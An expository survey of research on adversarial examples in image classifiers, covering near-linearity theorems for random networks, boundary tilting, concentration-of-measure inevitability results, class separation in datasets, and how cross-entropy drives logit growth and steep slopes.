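For the same reason, training on noisy images is a poor defence. Most of the noise has almost no effect on the output, so the network has little to learn from it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on MNIST with random noise added to every pixel. The one-step attack still caused error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Sutton and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that even training with large noise didn't make networks much harder to attack, though it reduced their accuracy a lot.

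### Adversarial examples in random networks

The success of the one-step attack suggests that deep networks are nearly linear around ordinary inputs, but it doesn't prove it. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved it for networks with one hidden layer and random weights. Their network has d inputs and k hidden units:

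f(x) = (1/√k) · [a₁ψ(w₁ · x) + a₂ψ(w₂ · x) + … + a_kψ(w_k · x)]

Here ψ is the activation function, each a is randomly +1 or −1, and each w is a random vector of length about 1. The sign of f(x) gives the class. The input x has length √d, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1.

The proof establishes three facts:

- The output f(x) has a size of about 1. It is a sum of k terms, each of ordinary size and random sign, which comes to about √k before the division by √k.
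- The gradient also has a length of about 1, because it is a similar sum of k random vectors.
- The gradient barely changes within any distance much shorter than √d. A move of length 1 changes each w · x by only about 1/√d, so few units change their behaviour.

In a ReLU network with 3,072 inputs, a move of length 1 in a fixed direction switches only about 0.6% of the units on or off. But an attack follows the gradient, which depends on the weights, so its direction is not fixed in advance. Bubeck and colleagues therefore show that the gradient stays nearly constant in every direction at once.

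The output is about 1 away from zero and changes at a rate of about 1 along the gradient, so a step of length about 1 in that direction can reverse the output's sign. This step is tiny compared with the input, which has length √d.

For a wide ReLU network, the typical size of the output and the length of the gradient are both about 0.71, so half of all inputs lie within about 0.67 of the decision boundary. That distance is 1.2% of the input vector's length when each input has 3,072 values, and less than 0.2% when it has 150,528.

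Near x, the output of such a function changes by less than the input does. If a sigmoid function turned the output into a probability, an output of 0.7 would give the chosen class a probability of 67%, and a step that changed the output to −0.7 would lower this to 33%. The transition is gradual, and the function looks discontinuous only because the step is so small compared with the input.

Bubeck and colleagues also tested random networks with up to six hidden layers. For each setting, they drew 10,000 combinations of network and input and looked for a step along the gradient that reversed the sign of the output. With one hidden layer, they found such a step in every case once the network had more than about 50 inputs and 50 hidden units. The same was true of deeper networks, but only with more inputs and wider layers. The size of the smallest successful step hardly changed as the networks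 grew.

For ReLU networks, they note that the proof would also work with a step in the direction a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_kw_k, which does not depend on the input. A single direction can therefore fool such a network on most inputs. This fits earlier experiments by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who found single changes that each fool a trained network on many different images.

Other theorems cover networks of different shapes. In 2020, Daniely and Shacham proved that gradient descent finds adversarial examples in random ReLU networks where each layer is much narrower than the one before, though it takes several steps. Bubeck and colleagues' theorem extends this to ReLU networks with many more hidden units than inputs, but excludes networks whose width grows exponentially with the number of inputs. In 2021, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri extended the analysis to ReLU networks with many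 layers, again with a limit on width.

These limits left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) showed that they are not. It covers networks of any width, as long as the width and the number of inputs both grow without limit, and allows almost any continuous activation function. Montanari and Wu check only the direction of the gradient, so they don't have to prove that the network is nearly linear in every direction around x. This is possible because the gradient's dependence on the first-layer weights W involves only the products Wx. The part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x is still random and independent, so they can calculate how the output at x and the output after the step vary together.

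The result depends on the scale of the inputs. Montanari and Wu give the example of an activation function that outputs zero until its input exceeds 1. If x is much shorter than √d, every hidden unit will probably receive a value well below 1, so a small change to x will not change the network's output.

### How the gradient grows with input dimension

As the number of inputs to a random network grows, the gradient's Euclidean length stays about the same, but the sum of its entries' absolute values increases. That sum limits how much an attacker can change the output by changing every input value by ε. If a gradient of length 0.71 is spread randomly over d inputs, the sum is about 0.56√d, or 31 for 3,072 inputs and 219 for 150,528.

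Half of the random ReLU networks' outputs are smaller than 0.48, so small input changes can reverse them. Typical input values are about 1, and changing each by about 0.002 is enough at ImageNet size. At CIFAR-10 size, it takes about 0.015 per value.

*First-order adversarial vulnerability of neural networks and input dimension* (Simon-Gabriel et al., 2019) connects vulnerability to input dimension through the size of the gradient. However, the output on ordinary images can also grow with the dimension.

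Suppose we enlarge an image by replacing every pixel with a 2 × 2 block of copies, which quadruples the number of inputs. To keep the slope of a linear classifier the same, we give each copy half the original weight. An attack with the same ε now shifts the output twice as far, as the √n rule predicts. But the output on the unaltered image also doubles, so fooling the classifier takes the same change per pixel as before.

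More inputs therefore bring the boundary closer only if the output grows more slowly than the combined effect of the small input changes. This happens in random networks because the weights are unrelated to the input, so most of their contributions to the output cancel. Training fits the weights to the images, so a trained network's output might grow faster.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed a different explanation, called boundary tilting. *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) groups it with theories that attribute adversarial examples to a decision boundary lying close to the data manifold, the thin region of input space that real images occupy.

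A linear example shows how a boundary can tilt towards the data without affecting accuracy. Suppose every image in class A has the value 10 along some direction u, and every image in class B has −10. Along a perpendicular direction v, all images have the value 0. A classifier that outputs the value along u is always right, and its boundary is 10 away from every image.

Now suppose the classifier also adds 100 times the input's value along v. Every image has a value of 0 along v, so this doesn't change the classifier's output on any image. But its slope rises from 1 to about 100, and the boundary distance falls from 10 to 0.1. Both classifiers are linear and have the same number of inputs and the same accuracy.

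The boundary distance therefore depends on the angle between the weights and the difference between the classes, as well as on linearity and high dimension. High-dimensional images leave a lot of room for tilting. As Salvatore and colleagues found, natural images in a CIFAR-10 class spread over only about 10 of 3,072 dimensions, so a network can put weight on many directions like v with little effect on its accuracy. Whether training puts weight on them depends on the algorithm, which a later section covers.

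Gao and colleagues make a related objection to the linear explanation. Every classifier, including the best possible one, handles random noise better than a change of the same length chosen to fool it. The gap between random and chosen changes therefore can't explain why neural networks are so fragile. Gao and colleagues instead compare the worst case for a network with the worst case for an optimal classifier.

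The simplest example has d data points, each with d random coordinates and its own class. Any two points are about √(2d) apart. A classifier that picks the nearest point can therefore tolerate any change shorter than about half that distance, which is 39 for d = 3,072.

The alternative is a linear network that outputs 1 for the correct class of each point and 0 for the other classes. To give 0 on the other d − 1 points, the weight vector for a class must be perpendicular to all of them, which leaves only one direction. The class's own point has a length of about 55, but its component in that direction is only about 1. An attacker needs to change only this component and a similarly small one for another class. The total change stays below a fixed size however large d is, so the network's robustness is only about 1/√d of the best possible.

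Gao and colleagues call this feature compression, because the network bases its decision on a small part of what distinguishes the classes. The theorem requires an exact fit to purely random data, so it shows how bad a linear network can be rather than how trained networks usually behave. Gao and colleagues also obtain a similar √d gap for linear networks on a problem with two classes and 2^d data points.

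### From random weights to trained networks

The theorems on random networks do not apply directly to trained ones, because the proofs require the weights to be independent of the input. Montanari and Wu describe the random network as the function a network computes at initialization. The network has not yet learned to give correct answers at that stage, so reversing its output is not an error in the usual sense. Training then increases both the slope and the logits.

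The one-step attack on trained maxout networks suggests that near-linearity often survives training, though it doesn't have to. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on both ordinary and adversarial examples, its error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck and colleagues note that Madry and others later fooled networks trained this way with multi-step attacks. In such networks, the gradient at the image is not a reliable guide to the boundary, though the boundary may be close.

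Gao and colleagues tested their theory on trained networks, starting with linear networks that had 12 inputs. In the 18 runs that fitted the data perfectly and whose weights pointed roughly in the direction the theory predicts, the networks tolerated on average 36% as much input change as a nearest-point classifier. The theory predicted 33%. In a separate set of ten runs, one network's weights pointed in a very different direction, and it tolerated 78%, while the theory predicted 7%. Two networks with the same design and perfect training accuracy can therefore differ greatly in boundary distance.

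They also tested a convolutional network on MNIST, using five images of the digit 7. They erased part of the upper stroke of each one until the network classified it as a 1, and took half the length of this edit as the change an ideal classifier should tolerate. The one-step attack succeeded with changes 25% to 82% of that length. The lowest possible robustness in the theorem, 1/√d, is under 4% for an MNIST image, so this network was much more robust than the worst case.

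For ImageNet, Gao and colleagues compared each of four photographs of English springer spaniels with the nearest photograph of an Afghan hound. Their attack made the classifier label the spaniel as a hound by changing its photograph by 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two photographs. Their theory predicted 3% to 8%. The size of the change was almost the same in all four cases, between 5.80 and 5.87, which suggests that it depended more on the attack's settings than on the true distance to the boundary.

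The gradient was almost perpendicular to the line between the two photographs, as the theory predicts. The cosine of the angle was usually less than 0.01, about what two unrelated directions would give in so many dimensions. But if the slope had stayed constant along that line, the predicted attack would have been less than 1% with angles this close to perpendicular. The prediction could be larger only because the network was much steeper somewhere between the photographs than at the spaniel, so it was not close to linear over the whole distance.

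The comparison with an ideal classifier is also less justified for photographs than for the random points in the theorem. Half the pixel distance to the nearest hound is the right benchmark for a classifier that picks the nearest stored image, but such a classifier would do badly on ImageNet because two photographs of the same breed can differ in almost every pixel.

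## Whether the classification task itself forces a jump

The correct label of an image jumps from one class to another, while a network's logits change continuously. How steep the network must be depends on the distance between the classes. Suppose a single logit must be at least 1 on every image of one class and at most −1 on every image of the other. If the two closest images of different classes are a distance g apart, the logit must change by at least 2 over that distance, so its slope must reach at least 2/g somewhere between them. A slope of 0.2 is enough for g = 10, but g = 0.01 requires a slope of 200. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) similarly points out that a classifier that fits two very close training points of different classes has a large Lipschitz constant near them.

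If the classes touch, g is zero and no continuous function can meet the requirement, but a continuous function can still give the right labels. If the input is a number x and its class depends on whether x is positive, a logit equal to x has the right sign everywhere except at 0, and its slope is 1. Touching classes therefore force a steep slope only if the classifier must stay confident right up to the border between them. Even without that requirement, some inputs must lie close to the classifier's boundary. In this example, an input of 0.001 lies within 0.001 of the boundary of every accurate classifier.

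### Claims that continuity is the obstacle

Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023) argue in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* that continuity itself can prevent a network from being both accurate and robust. Their theorem concerns decision boundaries in spaces of complex numbers, where each piece of the boundary is the set of zeros of some complex-differentiable function. According to the theorem, a continuous classifier for the whole boundary exists only if the whole boundary is the set of zeros of a single such function. They say that holes in the space can make this impossible.

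For real images, a continuous function can reproduce any boundary between two classes exactly, including the most robust one. Let A and B be the regions that an ideal classifier assigns to the two classes, and define the logit at x as the distance from x to B minus the distance from x to A. The logit is positive inside A, negative inside B and zero on the boundary between them. It is continuous, and its slope never exceeds 1. This construction does not establish whether a network of practical size can learn the function.

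Barati and colleagues trained one classifier on ordinary MNIST images, attacked it with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and used a detector to pick out some of the adversarial examples. They then trained a second classifier on those examples alone and a third on both sets. The first scored 89.0% on ordinary test images, and the second scored 90.0% on adversarial ones. The third scored 88.6% on the ordinary images and 88.0% on the adversarial ones. A single continuous classifier therefore did slightly worse than a discontinuous one that switches between the first two. In a similar test with ordinary ReLU networks, the shortfall was statistically clear over 20 repetitions.

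The switching classifier has an advantage unrelated to continuity, because each of its two networks learns an easier task. A gap of two percentage points or less after five passes through the data could come from limited capacity or short training. Barati and colleagues also note that an attacker with access to both networks could evade both. On CIFAR-10, their classifier reached only 25% accuracy and the attack produced no adversarial examples, so they draw no conclusion from that dataset. They acknowledge that the question remains open.

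Badger (2023), in *Adversarial Examples from Dimensional Invariance*, starts from the topological theorem that no continuous function maps a plane one-to-one onto a line. When two curves in the plane cross at a single point, a one-to-one function that is continuous along the first curve maps that curve onto an interval of the line, with the crossing point inside it. The function must map the rest of the second curve outside that interval, because the first curve already fills it, so the function jumps at the crossing.

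A classifier turns thousands of pixel values into a few logits. Badger found that trained classifiers gave a different output for every image in their datasets, after he removed duplicates from one dataset. He argues that the classifiers therefore resemble one-to-one maps and must be nearly discontinuous. But the theorem applies only to functions that are one-to-one over all inputs, and Badger concedes that networks are not. A function can give every image in a finite set a different output without being steep. For example, projecting the images onto a line in almost any direction does this with a slope of 1.

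To test the idea, Badger measured how much a network's output changed per unit of input change, under an attack and under random noise, and tracked the ratio of the two as the input changes shrank. The ratio grew for classifiers and for autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their input) with narrow middle layers, but hardly grew for autoencoders without them. However, the ratio can be large even for a smooth function. For a linear function with 784 equal weights, it is about 28 at every size of change, because the attack's chosen signs add up while random signs mostly cancel. Badger also found that for an image generator whose input and output have different dimensions, the ratio grew little before training and a lot afterward. The change in dimension was the same both times, so it can't be the only cause of the growth.

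### Why almost every point can lie near a boundary

Another group of arguments concerns distance to the boundary and does not use continuity. These arguments rely on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional spaces to have almost all their volume near any set that is not too small.

The simplest case is a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions. A random point on it typically lies only about 1/√n from the equator, for the same reason that noise moves an image so little in any one direction. If we cut the sphere in half at the equator, nearly every point is within about 0.07 of the cut when n = 3,072. No other way of cutting the sphere in half leaves fewer points that close to the cut. This follows from the isoperimetric inequality, which says that if we take any region covering at least half of the sphere and add every point within a distance ε of it, the result is at least as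 big as if we had started with a half sphere.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turn this into a theorem about classifiers. It has two assumptions:

- The classifier assigns at most half of the sphere to class c.
- Points of class c are nowhere more than V times as dense as they would be if they were spread evenly over the sphere.

A random point of class c is then either misclassified already or within ε of a point that gets another label, with probability at least

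1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

Distances are measured along the surface of the sphere. With n = 3,072, V = 1 and ε = 0.1, the exponential is about 2.1 × 10⁻⁷, so at most about one point in seven million is safe. By comparison, two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.57 apart. With n = 150,528, the size of an ImageNet input, at least 99.96% of points are unsafe even at ε = 0.01.

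The theorem holds for any way of dividing up the sphere, whether or not a continuous function produced it. It therefore doesn't constrain how steep a classifier is, and one with a gentle slope everywhere would satisfy it as well as one that jumps.

With a modest gap between the classes, the theorem guarantees nothing. Suppose class A occupies only the part of the northern half more than 0.1 from the equator, and class B the matching part of the southern half. A classifier that cuts the sphere at the equator is then always right, and no change of 0.1 can make it misclassify a point. This is consistent with the theorem, because in 3,072 dimensions each class fits into less than one seven-millionth of the sphere, so V exceeds seven million and the guaranteed probability falls below zero.

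Shafahi and colleagues also prove a version for images with pixel values between 0 and 1. If a class spreads evenly over all such images, at least 99.3% of its members are misclassified or lie within a Euclidean distance of 1 of an image with a different label. This distance doesn't depend on the number of pixels. Divided evenly among an image's pixel values, it allows a change of 0.018 per value for CIFAR-10 and 0.0026 for ImageNet, where the change is less than one step on the 255-step scale. But this guarantee also weakens quickly as the class becomes denser, and soon disappears. A CIFAR-10 class that merely avoids the top 1% of the brightness range for every value is already more than 10¹³ times as dense as an even spread. Rescaling the pixel values could restore the guarantee for that class, but not for one that occupies a thin, curved region.

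### Other inevitability theorems

The other main theorems differ in what they assume about the data and the classifier's errors. Gilmer and colleagues studied points on two concentric spheres, with each point labelled by the sphere it lies on. A classifier that compares a point's distance from the centre with a threshold halfway between the two radii makes no errors, and its boundary is as far from the data as possible. Concentration matters once a classifier makes mistakes. If it misclassifies one point in a thousand on a unit sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all points lie within 0.056 of a misclassified point.

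Mahloujifar and colleagues extended this reasoning to any distribution with strong enough concentration. Their result applies to every classifier that makes some errors, but not to a perfect one, as Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. Fawzi and colleagues showed that if a smooth function generates images from random Gaussian vectors, every classifier of those images has adversarial examples.

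*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) uses the same geometry to compare real networks with a flat boundary. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors 1% of the time, a flat boundary would be 2.33σ away. With σ = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, that is 0.23, although the noise itself has a length of about 5.5. In one comparison, an attack found an error at a distance of 0.159, where the flat model predicted 0.081. In another, it found one at 0.189, where the model predicted 0.246. In these cases, the network's error rate in noise roughly accounts for how close the boundary is, without assuming the boundary has an unusual shape. This does not explain why the network makes errors in noise at all.

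Shafahi and colleagues' theorem covers even perfect classifiers, but only because it counts every change of label, including those a person would agree with. If the classes fill the sphere and touch, a tiny move can change the true class of a point near the border, and a perfect classifier is right to change its label too. People see no change of class after such small edits to photographs, so the real classes of photographs cannot be arranged this way.

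### Whether image classes meet the conditions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption about density by scaling the same high-resolution photographs down to several sizes. As the number of pixels rose, the share of image space that each class occupied fell exponentially, so the density of the classes grew exponentially. This growth makes the guarantee for the cube vacuous.

Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. Real image classes appear to have this property, but it isn't enough for robustness, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

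Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues still found that the networks became easier to fool as resolution increased, across different architectures, including some designed for robustness. Making a network choose a particular wrong class took only a little more distortion than making it choose any wrong class, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. The researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the interaction of geometry with the data or in the networks' architecture. The theorems don't settle this because their assumptions fail on the same images.

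In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured the distance between classes in four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of the ImageNet classes). For each image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value.

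| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Usual attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |

With a few exceptions, any two images of different classes are more than twice the attack limit apart, so an attacker who changes both cannot make them identical. The exceptions in SVHN were one image that appeared twice with different labels and one very noisy image, and Yang and colleagues left out these three of the 73,257 examples. The exceptions in Restricted ImageNet were three pairs of duplicates and two noisy images.

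They then proved that separated classes always allow a robust classifier with a limited slope. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart. Give each class a score equal to the distance from x to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and choose the class with the lowest score:

f_i(x) = dist(x, class i) / r

An image of class y has a score of 0 for y and at least 2 for every other class. Changing the image by less than r alters each score by less than 1, so y still has the lowest score and the label stays correct. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, more than three times the usual attack limit. The slope of each score is at most 1/r, or about 9.4 per unit of pixel change. A classifier for these datasets therefore doesn't have to be steep or have its boundary close to the images.

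Yang and colleagues point out that this conclusion covers only the images in the datasets, not every image that could belong to the classes. They argue that any closer pairs must be rare, because none turned up in the test sets. They also cite work that computed the lowest error any classifier could have under attack on standard datasets and found it to be zero at the usual attack limits.

However, distances between samples are weak evidence about the classes, because high-dimensional images are nearly always far apart. If 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 size had random pixel values and random labels, every pair would almost certainly differ by more than 0.9 in at least one value, so the dataset would easily pass the separation test. Yang and colleagues' theorem would then imply that a robust classifier exists for those images, even though no classifier could predict the labels of new ones.

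Adversarial training, which trains a network on altered images, shows the same difference between fitting and predicting. Yang and colleagues' network correctly classified about 93% of CIFAR-10 training images under attack but only 43.5% of test images. A network can therefore be robust around the images it learned from but fail to extend that robustness to new ones.

### What human vision shows

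People recognize objects accurately and don't change their answers after the edits that fool networks. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, take this as proof that robust and accurate classifiers exist for many visual tasks. This is strong evidence that high dimension alone doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable, since a person looking at an image on a screen sees the same pixels as a network.

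Human resistance to adversarial examples is weaker evidence about how far human decision boundaries lie from ordinary images. Attackers build these examples by following a network's gradient, and nobody can compute the gradient of a person's visual system. People resist changes designed to fool networks, but small changes that fool people could still exist. People are also accurate partly by definition, because people supplied the labels.

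Even when a robust classifier exists, a network may not be able to learn one from the data it has. Prach and Lampert prove this with an artificial task. All inputs but the last are randomly +1 or −1, and a fixed rule assigns a label to each combination. The last input is +δ for one label and −δ for the other, where δ is tiny. A classifier that uses only the last input is always right and has a slope of 1, but its boundary is only δ away from each example. A classifier that applies the rule can ignore the last input and tolerate any change smaller than 1.

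That rule is hard to learn because it can be any rule at all. For 50,000 training examples, the theorem uses a task with 23 inputs, and the first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations. The training data cover at most 1.2% of these. An attacker can erase the last input by setting it to 0, and the learner then has to guess on combinations it has never seen. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning algorithm has a robust accuracy below 51%. A robust solution exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but 50,000 examples are far too few to learn the robust one. Images are more regular than this task, so the theorem doesn't show how much data robust image classification needs.

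### The region a network assigns to a class

If real classes occupy tiny, separated regions, a network still has to assign the rest of image space to some class, and the data say little about where. Salvatore and colleagues locate the cause of adversarial examples here, in the size of the region where a network is confident of a class. As described earlier, they sampled this region by adjusting images of random noise. They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio:

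d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions, chosen so that the samples' coordinates along different directions are uncorrelated. If all the variances are equal, the ratio is D. If one variance is 9, another is 1 and the rest are zero, the ratio is 100/82, or about 1.2, because most of the variance is along one direction.

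The figures given earlier for the standard CIFAR-10 network, about 3,060 for a class region and about 10 for natural images, use this measure. A second estimate, from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. For a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, while natural images again had about 20.

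To connect dimension with closeness, they model the region as an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions, with a random centre. A random image x then has an expected squared distance from it of about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the root-mean-square length of the ellipsoid's semi-axes. The difference between two random pixel values has a variance of 1/6, so each dimension the ellipsoid doesn't span adds 1/6 to the squared distance on average. In the other d dimensions, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of that distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface contributes.

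In simulations with D = 3,072 and semi-axes between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell from about 500 for ellipsoids with few dimensions to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The formula gives only about 11 in the full-dimensional case, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere and so ignores its short axes. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, but an attack that changes every value by 8/255 moves an image by only 1.7. The toy model therefore explains why a region with more dimensions is closer, but not why it is as close as adversarial examples are.

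Salvatore and colleagues tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks whose robust accuracy ranged from 0% to about 71%. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust ones. Their class regions also lay farther from random noise images, with squared distances of up to about 600, compared with nearly zero for the networks with the highest ratios. Distances measured from photographs instead of noise were slightly shorter but followed nearly the same pattern.

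However, a network can have a high ratio and still be considerably robust. One network with 43% robust accuracy had ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, so its frog region spread almost as widely as the standard network's regions.

The starting noise probably accounts for much of the measured dimension. The search stops as soon as the network is confident, which takes only a small change in a standard network, so the samples are still mostly noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would give a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR-10 size and 130,800 at ImageNet size, close to the values measured for standard networks. If the search started from photographs of other classes, small changes would again be enough, and the samples would have a ratio close to that of photographs.

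A control experiment also supports this. Salvatore and colleagues sampled images that CLIP, a network that matches images with text, scored as strong matches for a given phrase. The ratio was about the same for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom", over 135,000 in both cases. They take this as evidence that the network's categories differ greatly from human ones, but the ratios would also be similar if they mainly reflected the starting noise.

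The word "dimension" can mislead here too, because the region is full-dimensional in the usual sense for every network, including the most robust. Since a network is continuous, the region includes a small ball around each of its images. The set of images that a person would confidently call a cat is also full-dimensional, since faint noise in any direction leaves a cat recognizable. Comparing a network's whole region with a collection of natural photographs, rather than with this larger set, exaggerates the gap between human and machine.

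The measurements still show that standard networks have confident regions for each class very close to both noise and photographs. But the participation ratio and the distance are not independent evidence for this. If the search moves the noise further to reach a region, it also changes the samples more, which can lower their participation ratio, so the correlation between ratio and distance could come partly from the method.

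The correlation with robust accuracy also doesn't show that high dimension causes fragility, because adversarial training could affect both. It pushes the decision boundary away from photographs, and it may also make the network need larger, more organized changes before it confidently classifies noise as a cat. Salvatore and colleagues point out that nobody had trained the 18 networks to reduce the dimension of these regions, so the experiment never varied dimension on its own. A more direct test would shrink the regions without training on adversarial examples, then measure whether the boundary had moved away from photographs.

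## What the loss function contributes

A slope of 4 is enough for a network to give logits of 1 and −1 to two images at a distance of 0.5, but training usually continues past those values. Training lowers a loss function, a number that measures how badly the network does on the training images. Most classifiers use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the logits of correctly classified images move further from zero, however large they already are.

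### Why the logits keep growing

Take a classifier with two classes and a single logit, and let m be that logit with its sign chosen so that a positive value favours the correct class. The loss on one image is

ln(1 + exp(−m))

The loss is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.31 at m = 1, 0.0067 at m = 5 and 0.000045 at m = 10. It never reaches zero, because exp(−m) is positive for every finite m. Raising m therefore always lowers the loss, even on an image the network already classifies correctly and confidently.

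The benefit of raising m shrinks quickly, though. The loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + exp(m)) per unit of m, which is 0.27 at m = 1 and 0.000045 at m = 10. If gradient descent acted on m directly, m would grow roughly as the logarithm of training time, so ten times as much training would add about 2.3 to m.

*Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness* (Kanai, Yamada and colleagues, 2020) proves the equivalent result for any number of classes. It assumes that the network can produce any logits at each training image and that no image appears with two different labels. At a minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to every logit must be zero. For the correct class this derivative is p − 1, where p is the probability of that class, and for every other class it is that class's probability. These derivatives are all zero only if the correct class has a probability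 of exactly 1, which would require its logit to be infinitely far above the others. The best possible logits are therefore infinite, and the function that produces them has no finite Lipschitz constant.

### From a small loss to a steep slope

Real networks stop at a small loss, not at zero, but a small loss already forces a certain steepness. Suppose two images of opposite classes lie a distance r apart and the loss on each is at most η. Solving the loss formula for m gives

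m ≥ ln(1 / (exp(η) − 1)) ≈ ln(1/η)

The logit is then at least about ln(1/η) at one image and at most about −ln(1/η) at the other. It changes by twice that amount over the distance r, so somewhere on the line between the images the slope must reach at least about

2 · ln(1/η) / r

With r = 0.5 and η = 0.0001, ln(1/η) is 9.21, so the slope must reach about 37. Halving the loss raises the required slope by only 2.8, while halving the distance between the images doubles it. With more than two classes, the same bound applies to the difference between the logits of the two images' classes.

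*Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) considers a sequence of networks whose average two-class cross-entropy approaches zero on a training set containing at least two different examples with different labels. It proves that the Lipschitz constant and the norm of at least one weight matrix grow without limit, and that the predicted probabilities on the training set approach 0 or 1.

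Losses are never negative, so if their average approaches zero, each one does too. By the slope bound, the network's slope must then increase, because ln(1/η) grows while the distance r between two training images stays fixed. The weights must grow as well. The product of the layer norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, so it must increase with the slope, and with a fixed number of layers, this requires at least one layer's norm to grow.

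When Béthune and colleagues trained a convolutional network on MNIST, the norm of its weights rose fivefold over 25 passes through the data, while accuracy on held-out images stayed at about 99%. They suggest that it has gone mostly unnoticed that the loss has no minimum because the gradient shrinks and 32-bit arithmetic introduces rounding errors. Weight decay and early stopping also keep the weights of practical networks from growing very large.

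### Sharper transitions at the same boundary

Logit growth sharpens the transition between classes but does not necessarily move the boundary. The values in the table are for the two images that are 0.5 apart, and they hold if the logit changes at a constant rate between them.

| Loss on each image | Logits at the two images | Slope | Distance over which the probability falls from 99% to 1% | Boundary distance |
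|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | ±4.6 | 18 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.0001 | ±9.2 | 37 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.00000001 | ±18.4 | 74 | 0.12 | 0.25 |

The slope quadruples from the top row to the bottom one, yet the boundary stays halfway between the images, as far from both as it can be. The rescaling argument applies here too, except that training does the rescaling. Kanai and colleagues qualify their theorem in the same way, since the logit gaps at the training images are also infinite. They argue that the danger is how such a function might behave on inputs outside the training set.

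Cross-entropy can therefore explain why a network assigns a probability near 1 to a wrong answer just past the boundary. It could explain why the boundary lies so close to photographs only if it also changed the shape of the function the network learns.

A loss that stops falling at a finite logit does not guarantee a distant boundary either. Squared error is lowest when the outputs equal fixed targets, such as 1 for one class and −1 for the other. In the example above, reaching these targets requires a slope of 4, and the boundary is again 0.25 from each image. The hinge loss, max(0, c − m), is zero once m reaches a threshold c. Béthune and colleagues note that this loss has a minimum but does not guarantee an ordinary network any particular margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training points. If the network's slope is steep enough, it can meet the threshold even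 if the boundary is close to those points.

### Limiting the logits

If logit growth also harmed the shape of the function, keeping the logits small during training might make networks harder to fool. Kanai and colleagues compared three ways of doing this:

- Label smoothing replaces the target probability of 1 with a slightly lower one and shares the remainder among the other classes. With ten classes and a target of 0.9, the best logit gap is ln 81, or about 4.4.
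- Logit squeezing adds a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the logit vector. At the optimum, no logit is larger than 1/λ in size.
- The bounded logit function, their own proposal, sits just before softmax. It resembles the S-shaped function tanh but peaks at an input of about 2.4 and then falls slightly, so neither its inputs nor its outputs benefit from growing without limit.

ResNet-18 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 with many settings of these methods, then attacked with projected gradient descent that could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. Robust accuracy was almost zero once the average length of the logit vector exceeded about seven, though some networks with shorter vectors did much better.

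An ordinary tanh before softmax also limits the logits, but its inputs can keep growing because tanh approaches its bounds without reaching them. Networks with large tanh inputs were still easy to fool, even though their logits were small.

The apparent gains were also open to doubt because Mosbach and colleagues had found in 2018 that logit squeezing seemed mainly to distort the gradients that attacks follow. An attack can then fail even though the boundary is as close as before. Kanai and colleagues therefore also used Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8/255, with 5,000 attempts per image.

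| Training | ResNet-18 | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Logit squeezing | 20.1% | 30.2% |
| Label smoothing | 27.6% | 38.4% |
| Bounded logit function | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Adversarial training | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| Adversarial training with bounded logit function | 53.8% | 60.9% |

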